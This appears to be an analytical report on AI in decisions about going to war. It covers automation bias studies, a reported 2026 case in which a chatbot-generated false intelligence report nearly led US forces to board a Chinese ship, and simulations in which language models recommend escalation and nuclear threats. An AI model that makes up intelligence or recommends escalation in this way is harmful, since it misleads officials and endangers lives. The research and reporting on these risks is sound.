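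The 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way is the least certain number in the calculation. If the chance were 1 in 100, half of the alarms would be right, and if it were 1 in 10, about 92 per cent would be. Nobody knows the true figure for a particular neighbour in a particular month. Leaders who already expect war will use a high one, often without noticing, and an alarm will then seem to confirm their belief. In 1983 a Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be false, partly because he thought a real attack would look different.

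### Cheap prediction and scarce data

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay build a general argument on this dependence. They treat machine learning as a cheap form of prediction, by which they mean using available information to fill in missing information. A decision also needs data, and judgement about which outcomes matter and which mistakes are worse. When a product gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as when cheap printers increased the demand for ink. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction likewise makes data and human judgement more valuable.

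The attack detector fits this scheme well. A better algorithm could improve both the 99 per cent and the 1 per cent figures. The frequency of attacks has to be estimated from data, but someone has to judge which of the two mistakes is worse, and by how much. Officials have to make that judgement more often as the number of predictions grows.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI does best where data is plentiful and people agree on what they want. A bank looking for card fraud has millions of transactions, learns within weeks which ones were fraudulent, and knows that it wants less fraud. Military logistics is fairly similar. A decision to go to war has almost none of these features, so they would leave it to people. They warn of "premature automation", in which an organisation hands a task to machines before it has good enough data. They also expect adversaries to attack the data and judgement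 that an AI-equipped state depends on, which would make conflicts more confusing and not necessarily shorter.

Data is scarce partly because there have been few wars since 1945, as Deeks and colleagues had already pointed out. Another reason is that someone has to label past cases as real threats or false alarms to train a model, and for many crises nobody can. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its forces on alert because Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack, and Egypt did not attack. The alert may have been a mistake, or it may have deterred an attack. The outcome fits both explanations, so it can't be used to label the case. Countries also change their leaders, weapons and alliances between wars, and governments keep much of the best evidence secret. Simulated wars could supply thousands of extra cases, but the simulated enemy behaves as its designers believe the real one would, so the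 simulations can't test whether that belief is correct.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgement becomes more valuable, but that doesn't mean governments will supply more of it. As prediction gets cheaper, an organisation can hire better analysts, or it can buy more predictions and let the analysts go. They also wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and had in mind systems that produced scores and classifications. A language model will write a fluent paragraph about which risk is worse, and a tired official may sign it. Their argument about data seems as strong as ever, but their argument about judgement now looks more like advice on what people should keep for themselves than a forecast of what they will keep.

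### Movements and intentions

A moving tank column leaves physical evidence, such as reflected light and fuel use, and analysts can usually find out within days whether they counted it correctly. A model can therefore learn from many examples and be corrected quickly. A leader's intention can't be observed directly, and the leader may hide it, change it overnight, or not have formed it yet. Analysts may not learn whether they judged it correctly until archives open decades later. The intention may also depend on what the other side does next, so a state that reacts to a suspected plan can help bring it about.

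Even perfect information about movements may say very little about intentions, because the same movement can serve several. Suppose leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour means to attack and a 90 per cent chance that it is bluffing. It would mass troops on the border in 95 per cent of cases if it meant to attack, and in 90 per cent if it were bluffing. Satellites now show beyond doubt that the troops are there:

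chance of a real attack = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5 per cent

The sighting moves the estimate by half a percentage point, and sharper images or faster software would not move it further. Useful evidence shows something a bluffer wouldn't bother to do, such as stocking field hospitals with blood that will soon spoil, and adversaries know this too.

In the winter of 2021–22, commercial satellite images let anyone see Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. The American and British governments said publicly that Russia was likely to invade, while several European governments and, for a long time, Ukraine's president doubted it. They disagreed mostly about what Vladimir Putin wanted and whether he understood how damaging an invasion would be for Russia. The Americans got this right with help from secret sources, so intentions can be known, but counting tanks was not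 enough to reveal them.

China's military wants AI for the same work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined thousands of the military's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Its *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* concludes that the military is pursuing AI-enabled capabilities "across all domains", in areas that include intelligence, surveillance and command. The requests do not show what works, but they suggest that in a future crisis each side's software could be interpreting movements that the other side's software helped cause.

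### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe an assessment that went wrong at nearly every step. During the war with Iran that spring, they write, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was fighting Iran but was at peace with China, so a decision to board the ship by force would have been much closer to a new resort to force than to another strike in an existing war.

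Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* sets out the sequence that CNN's sources described. US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, and an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated as regular intelligence. Forces began to prepare an interception. Shortly before it was due to start, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the cargo error and AI's role in producing the report, and stopped the operation.

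The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the error. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The format normally signals that a trained person has weighed the sources, which was not the case here. Apparently nothing on the page would have prompted a reader to doubt the contents as they might doubt a chatbot's answer. Mixing open and secret sources could mislead in a similar way, since a conclusion that draws on several kinds of intelligence looks corroborated. But if one chatbot has done all the combining, its conclusion is a single piece of evidence, just as two detectors reading the same data count as one.

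Almost everything known about the case comes from anonymous sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The US military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources, speaking to CNN |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two anonymous sources |
| A chatbot misidentified the cargo, and AI formatted the report | CNN's anonymous sources |
| The report "almost started a war" | An anonymous source's opinion |
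| What the ship was carrying, and whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool | CNN could not establish either |
| Any of the above, officially | The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it |

Dozens of outlets ran the story, but they relied on CNN, so their number adds almost nothing to the evidence. The retellings also show how details change in a summary, which can happen without a chatbot. Most accounts attribute the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one source, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* described components of a nuclear weapons programme as "nuclear arms on board".

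Officials have said little in response. A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) carried the same statement and noted that Beijing had not yet commented. Two days later, Feng's (2026) *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese scholars on the danger of putting speed before verification, but scholars do not speak for the government. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general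 to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter relied on the public reports and referred to a "potential" AI hallucination, so it does not independently confirm those reports.

If CNN's sources are right, a late human review of the underlying intelligence stopped the operation. The analyst had missed the error, and so had whoever released the report and whoever started planning the interception. The public accounts do not identify the officials who looked again or explain why they did. If the rules required their review before any boarding, the system worked, though uncomfortably late, but if one of them simply thought the report looked odd, the next false report may get through. TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation,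 or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake.

There is some reason to think that the case was not isolated. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, one of CNN's sources said that AI hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Officials also told CNN that there was no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and wrote tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts surely concerned routine work, but even a very low error rate could produce serious mistakes at that volume. For example, if one prompt in a million (an invented rate) led to a serious false finding that somebody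 passed on, there would have been tens of such findings.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the mistake as a misuse of resources, because officials caught it in time. According to the article, boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances. That seems a fairer estimate than "almost started a war", since China could have responded in many ways short of fighting.

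American intelligence has also made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 it concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks while the two governments argued. They eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. The result embarrassed Washington, but the weeks of argument had led to an independent check of the cargo before any use of force. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2026 case suggests that anyone sought a similar inspection before the aircraft took off.

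## How officials use a machine's advice

The analyst in the Chinese ship case showed automation bias by accepting a chatbot's wrong answer. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a computer's advice when it deserves more weight than one's own opinion. An official can make either mistake while keeping full legal authority over the decision. Even accurate advice can mislead officials who cling to the first estimate they hear or choose from a list that leaves out the best option.

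### Two opposite mistakes

Kahn and colleagues divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the system raised no alarm. A government that watches a border with software could bomb a neighbour because of a false alert, or stop sending patrols because the software reports no threat.

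Better software doesn't necessarily stop people from relying too heavily on its advice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Staff have little reason to check a warning system that has been right through five years of peace.

Time pressure can lead people to reject a machine's correct advice or to accept its errors. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming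 missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both airmen.

Neither crew had more than a few minutes, and each seems to have fallen back on what it already believed. The Vincennes crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats that morning and expected an attack, while the Patriot operators had been trained to trust their system. A short deadline probably affects officials mainly by removing the chance to check the machine's advice, rather than by making them more or less likely to follow it. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* makes a related prediction, that judgement will become "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

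### The first number and the missing option

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards the first number they see. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. The wheel influenced their answers even though it was irrelevant to the question, so an intelligence system's estimate, which is relevant, could easily have a stronger effect. A sceptical minister who would have put the chance of attack at 20 per cent on his own may settle on 50 if the briefing opens with 70.

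A careful chairman asks the most junior people to speak first, so that they don't simply repeat their superiors' views. An AI assessment at the top of the briefing paper partly undoes this precaution, because everyone has read it before the meeting starts.

Wording matters as well as order. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as letting 400 die. Wood and colleagues list such framing effects among the basic problems of decision-support systems, along with action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

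A list of options also affects how an official sees the choices left off it. Suppose software offers a president three responses to a rival's mobilisation: strike the missile launchers tonight, strike them tomorrow with more aircraft, or blockade the ports. Each comes with forecast losses and a chance of success. He can reject all three, but waiting a week or sending an envoy will then look like a refusal to decide. The omission need not be deliberate. A planning model can calculate flights and fuel from data the armed forces already hold, but it has no such data on what an envoy would achieve. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* similarly predicts that AI support will favour quantifiable measures over qualitative ones.

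Designers could easily require every menu of options to include waiting and negotiation, but that might not be enough. If the menu lists negotiation as "outcome unknown" beside a strike with an "85 per cent chance of success", a tired official could mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for a sign that negotiation is the weaker option.

### What the experiments found

Most experiments on AI advice give people a single recommendation, which is simpler than a menu, and test whether they accept it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reported a test of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, described as either thoroughly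 tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among people who knew more. They compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model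 estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, rather than because they had better judgement about machines. They averaged 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer when advice contradicts it. The difference in resisting bad advice remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

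The cadets also treated advice from algorithms and people similarly. They switched after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that chance could explain. How the adviser's testing was described mattered more. Cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as thoroughly tested, and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. They seem to have weighed the advice sensibly, whether it came from an AI or a person.

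Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is less secure, because people can reject advice only if it contradicts their first answer, and the count seems to include trials in which it didn't. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and about 44 per cent of these, roughly 519, came with AI advice. The study analysed 516, so it seems to have excluded few, if any, trials in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. If those trials are in the count, a cadet who identified a plane correctly and then received correct advice was counted as averse for not switching. The true rate of aversion would then be much lower, though the result on automation bias would stand.

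Better evidence of aversion comes from a study of Israeli military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Shereshevsky, who ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

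Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study. The personnel in the comparison did not prefer a machine to a human colleague, though they may have trusted both too much. Closing the gap presumably meant approving more of the system's recommendations, which is an improvement only if they were sound.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found the opposite among civilians. Their participants briefly saw images, judged whether the people in them were enemies or civilians, and decided whether to kill. When a robot disagreed with them at random, they reversed their decisions most of the time. One likely reason for the difference from West Point is that these participants were unsure what they had seen and could not look again, while the cadets in the easy rounds had enough information to work out the answer.

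In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged between 36 and 55, and the United States draws its generals and admirals from this group. The sample was small, but each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems, which differed in nine features such as purpose, precision and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for systems of moderate precision and 0.70 for the most precise. It averaged 0.68 for collecting intelligence, about 0.07 more than for strikes. International regulation also raised trust, while rank made only a limited difference.

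These scores suggest mild trust, since 0.5 is the middle of the scale. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) had earlier described service members as questioning the merits of working with AI. Both descriptions may be fair, because people can trust a system moderately and still doubt that they should fight alongside it.

### From a test to a cabinet

None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to start a war. Even the officers at the war colleges imagined "a large war involving the United States" in which the Army adopts a new technology, so the decision to fight had already been made.

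| Participants | Task | How a cabinet's decision differs |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in nine countries, and West Point cadets | Identify an aircraft within seconds, then keep or change the answer | An aircraft has a correct identity, while an adversary's intentions may still be changing |
| Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | The choice concerns one target, not whether to fight |
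| American civilians | Identify enemies and decide whether to kill | Ministers usually deliberate in a group and can ask for more evidence |
| Officers at US war colleges | Rate their trust in imaginary systems | Ministers have to act on advice, not only rate it |

The identification tests are most relevant to analysts and operators, who do similar work when they label an image or judge an alert. Their mistakes can reach cabinets, so the results have some bearing there too. The tests are much weaker evidence about how ministers behave, because ministers seldom see a system's raw output and have to defend their choices in public. Public accountability could make ministers check more carefully, or make them want a machine's recommendation as protection from blame.

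The most damaging mistake probably depends on rank. A junior analyst may hesitate to overrule software that his commander has endorsed, even if he doubts it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's bias. A president can overrule even correct advice, and few people will stop him. Lushenko found little difference between ranks, but he compared senior officers with one another, not analysts with presidents.

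### When everyone consults the same system

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group suppress their doubts in order to agree. One of his examples was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the plan in writing but said little at the meetings, which he later regretted.

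AI could lead advisers to agree even without social pressure. Suppose nine advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a neighbour's intentions correctly. If they judge independently and then vote, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of the same system, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only as often as the system is. But the vote will always be unanimous, and the president may mistake that for overwhelming confidence. The loss of accuracy would be smaller in practice than these figures suggest, because advisers were never fully independent. They already read many of the same reports.

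Advisers who rely on software may also get worse at judging without it. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors later worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Those doctors had frequent practice, whereas an intelligence analyst may see only one real war scare in a career and so cannot easily rebuild a lost skill.

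Chains of command may also change, and Erskine's policy report leaves open whether this would make decisions better or worse. A minister who can query a database directly, without waiting for three layers of staff, might see bad news that an ambitious deputy would have softened. But he might not hear from the desk officer who remembers that the same brigade moved to the same border last spring and then went home. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that a tool's apparent ease of use can encourage hasty or under-resourced decisions, which seems most likely in organisations that have already dismissed officers like this one.

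### The people who connect the system

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) use the term "integrators" for the people who fit the software into a government's existing procedures, and think that research and public debate have neglected them. Integrators include project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface designers. They work between developers, who often know little about international politics, and users such as ministers and generals, who often know little about software.

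Integrators can influence a decision without attending the meeting. For example, they may decide whether the screen shows "78 per cent" or "likely", and whether a warning about missing satellite coverage appears on the first page or three clicks away. These are choices about anchors and frames, though integrators may see them as questions of layout.

Müller and colleagues use a blunder from March 2025 to show what can happen without trained integrators. Senior American officials discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and a journalist could read everything. One official's phone had stored the journalist's number under someone else's name, so the official added him by mistake. The encryption worked, but Müller and colleagues argue that integrators would have noticed that nothing verified who was in the group.

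Integrating an AI adviser is harder than integrating encryption, because failures are harder to recognise. The sender of a secret message may eventually find out that an enemy has read it if the enemy acts on it. But when a government carries out a pre-emptive strike that a system recommended, nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike. Officials can still check parts of the recommendation afterwards, such as whether the launchers were at the locations the system gave.

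Integrators also have too few users to test a design properly. An online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of customers and compare the results, but a country has one head of government, whose successor may want something different. Müller and colleagues add that integrators may keep quiet about a flaw because they rank far below the people they serve, who can overrule them or, if they are contractors, dismiss them. They also cite a 2003 American trial of planning software in which users avoided the richer tool and kept asking for one simple way to enter information. An integrator under similar pressure from a minister could easily simplify the output too, and might cut the statement of uncertainty first. The argument rests mainly on historical comparisons, not on observation of integrators in a government deciding on war.

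### Misplaced responsibility

Leaders might feel that a machine shares the blame for a war. In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), Erskine argues that people tend to see AI systems as more human than they are, and so may treat them as moral agents, able to bear responsibility for their actions. She thinks no existing system qualifies, because a moral agent must be able to reflect on its own conduct and aims and act on its conclusions. A machine can help cause a war, as a faulty gauge can help cause a plane crash, but punishing it would make no sense.

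If a prime minister nevertheless assigns part of the responsibility to the system, nobody bears that part. He may then feel the gravity of the decision less than if he had made it alone. Erskine concludes that states would become less likely to comply with international limits on the use of force.

Leaders have long blamed their advisers, as several did over the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003, but human advisers, unlike machines, can be called to an inquiry, explain what they meant, and lose their jobs. Blaming a machine also might not protect leaders. Lushenko expects that political and military leaders who adopted a machine's recommendation would probably suffer the consequences of a failed war, possibly including removal from office. Erskine's argument still holds if leaders feel relieved of responsibility before they decide, even if voters punish them later. Researchers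 could test for this effect in ordinary people, but for national leaders it remains a plausible conjecture.

### Vold's case for AI support

In *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, the philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI could make up for human weaknesses by improving leaders' memory, planning and grasp of what other people are thinking. She has since applied the argument to senior officers who advise governments on whether to fight. Psychologists have documented more than 200 biases in human judgment, and commanders rely heavily on intuition. Vold wants software to inform intuition rather than replace it, and to leave the choice to the person, because experts use intuition to pick out quickly what matters and a leader with very little time has few alternatives.

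One system she imagines would compare many possible courses of action, taking account of terrain, weather, the forces on each side and civilians in the area, and would rank the most promising. US Army guidance already allows a commander who is extremely short of time to have his staff develop only one plan. Software that screened hundreds of plans and showed him only four would still give him more choice than that.

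Vold also suggests diagrams that help advisers picture how a crisis might unfold, with alternative simulations to counter their biases. Her simplest proposal is to monitor fatigue. She cites the White House on 12 September 2001, when the president's advisers met with eyes puffy from lack of sleep. A watch could warn a defence secretary that he had slept for three hours in two days, without any theory of the enemy's intentions. He would have to consent, since the readings are intimate and a foreign intelligence service would want them.

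Vold claims only that such benefits are possible, and leaves others to weigh them against the risks. Her comparison is still useful because critics tend to compare AI-assisted decisions with careful human deliberation, when the real alternative may be a few exhausted people with one plan and a leader nobody wants to contradict. The proposals vary in difficulty. Measuring sleep is easy, but ranking courses of action requires evidence about how similar wars turned out, and very little exists.

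A small group could also use AI to challenge its own assumptions by asking a language model for the best case against the plan that everyone favours. A junior official who would never risk his career by contradicting the president could then share the model's objection without claiming it as his own. Schlesinger might have found it easier to speak up in 1961 if someone had done this.

Experience with human challengers suggests that raising an objection is easier than getting officials to act on it. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel set up a unit in its military intelligence to argue against the prevailing view, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. The American president attacked Iran in 2026, reportedly after hearing objections from his own advisers. In an experiment published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups produced more original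 ideas when a member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A model that objects on request resembles the devil's advocate.

A model can write a fluent case against any plan, good or bad, so a president learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. He learns more when a general who has supported him for years threatens to resign, because the general has a lot to lose. He therefore has to judge the model's objection by its content. The most useful objection would point to something officials can check before they decide, for instance that the rival has cancelled no leave and called up no reservists. The experiments give this some support, since cadets gave more weight to advisers with a record of testing, and the Israeli personnel stopped rating the machine lower once they had more detail.

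A record of good challenges would help too. Wars are too rare to supply one, but a system could build one on smaller questions, such as whether a neighbour's military exercise will end on schedule. Even then, someone with authority has to want the answer. A president who asks on the first morning for the best case against a strike will probably read it, but one who has already made up his mind can keep rewording the question until he gets the answer he wants.

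## What language models recommend in simulated crises

Officials can ask a language model whether to strike, as well as for the best case against striking. To learn how a model might answer, researchers give models invented crises and record their choices. The models often escalate, meaning they raise the intensity or scope of the conflict. How often they escalate depends heavily on the question and on the answers the researchers allow.

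### How a simulated crisis works

A simulation needs a scenario, roles for the models, a list of permitted actions, a number of turns and usually a score. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built the best-known early example in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how eight copies of one model each played a country with its own history and aims. The game started with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and ran for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another call to a language model then summarised the effects, and the next day began from that summary.

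Rivera's team scored each action from −2 points for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, so 30 offers of peace talks would cancel out one nuclear attack. The average score therefore combines how often a model escalated with how far it went. A country that made many small threats could score the same as one that stayed calm for two weeks and then launched a single missile.

The team ran each simulation ten times with each of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All five escalated at first and tended towards arms races, with no predictable pattern. A raw version of GPT-4, the only model that its developer had not refined with people's ratings of its answers, was the worst. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were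 rare. It also reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models. The paper further claims that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if militaries deployed such models, but this goes well beyond what these games can show.

A model's score means little unless we know what people would have done. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models and experts broadly agreed. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. It also notes that the game had no nuclear options.

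### One turn of a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London recorded much more of what happens within a turn. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn a model could choose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

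In each turn, the model first assesses the situation and its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next action, and finally picks a public signal and a real action, which need not match. The opponent does the same without seeing the model's choice. The program then compares the two actions and shifts territory towards the side that chose the higher one. A player with a large enough lead wins outright.

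In one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, Payne had told the players that the enemy meant to overthrow their government, and the game would end after turn 20. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional offensive (80). In its reasoning for turn 19, Gemini described GPT-5.2 as habitually doing less than it signalled, and forecast an all-out conventional attack (100). GPT-5.2 instead signalled and chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725), which its written reasoning described as "strictly limited to military targets".

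An accident then raised GPT-5.2's strike by three steps, to an attack on the capital and population centres (1,000), and the game ended. Payne's program gives nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps, to represent mistakes and unauthorised acts. The final score alone doesn't show that the attack was accidental. Payne says in his main text that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks, but in some footnotes he describes this one as GPT-5.2's choice. In another game, Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack.

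### What the nuclear games found

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it seems to count every choice at 450 or above, including two (850 and 950) that are threats to attack cities or preparations for an attack. In its reasoning in one game, Claude favoured the threat at 850 partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". The finding that models readily made nuclear threats is more secure, since at least one side made them in every game.

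The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight concessions on the list, even when they were losing. Payne suggests that training may have made giving way harder to learn than escalating, or that the models' reasoning treats any concession as ruinous to a reputation. The rules offer a simpler explanation. A game can end in a knockout, a surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. Territory goes to whoever chooses the higher action, so a player who proposed a ceasefire could only lose ground.

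Deadlines made a large difference. In nine games the players knew only that play would stop after 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

Several of the deadline scenarios also had higher stakes, so this doesn't establish that shrinking decision time makes models dangerous. In one, Payne told the players that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. The fairest comparison is a contest over mineral deposits, which had a 15-turn deadline but no threat to either state's survival. GPT-5.2 peaked between 450 and 725 in its two games there, and never went above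 450 in the games without a deadline. The deadline probably mattered by itself, though two games are very little evidence.

When a prompt sets a deadline, a language model can still do as much processing on the last turn as on the first, because only the text about its situation has changed. Ministers with ten minutes to decide, by contrast, have less chance to check a report or hear an objection. Payne's games show how models respond to a last chance to avoid defeat, which leaders may also face, but they do not show what happens when somebody has too little time to think.

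### What raises the recommendation for war

Payne's players were already in a confrontation. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested something closer to the decision to begin a war. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a story at once to measure the effect of each. The model played a leader considering an invasion or another intervention in one of five stories that resemble recent or feared wars, and answered with a number from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade).

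Seven features could each take two values, which made 128 versions of each story. For example, domestic support was 25 or 65 per cent, and the chance of a quick victory was at most 30 or at least 70 per cent. Chupilkin gave each version to GPT-4o mini 100 times, for 64,000 answers in total.

The average answer was about 35. High domestic support raised it by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. Universal international condemnation lowered it by almost 10, and heavy military losses, civilian deaths and economic damage lowered it by less, civilian deaths least of all. If the effects simply add together, the average would be about 11 when support and the chance of victory were both low, and about 59 when both were high. Neither domestic support nor the chance of victory bears on whether the other country is a threat, though a politician might reason the same way.

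Chupilkin repeated the test on four other models. Most also gave the greatest weight to support and the chance of victory, although in Claude 3.5 Sonnet a better chance of victory lowered the score. The averages ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o almost never favoured war, but GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same company and generation, averaged 35 on the same stories.

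Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of the 2026 tests. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. The team then varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

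Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of these answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often (58 per cent) but also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent), so a model's usual caution is a poor guide to how often it will recommend nuclear use.

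The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. The share of nuclear answers also varied by country. It was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others.

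### Why the tests disagree

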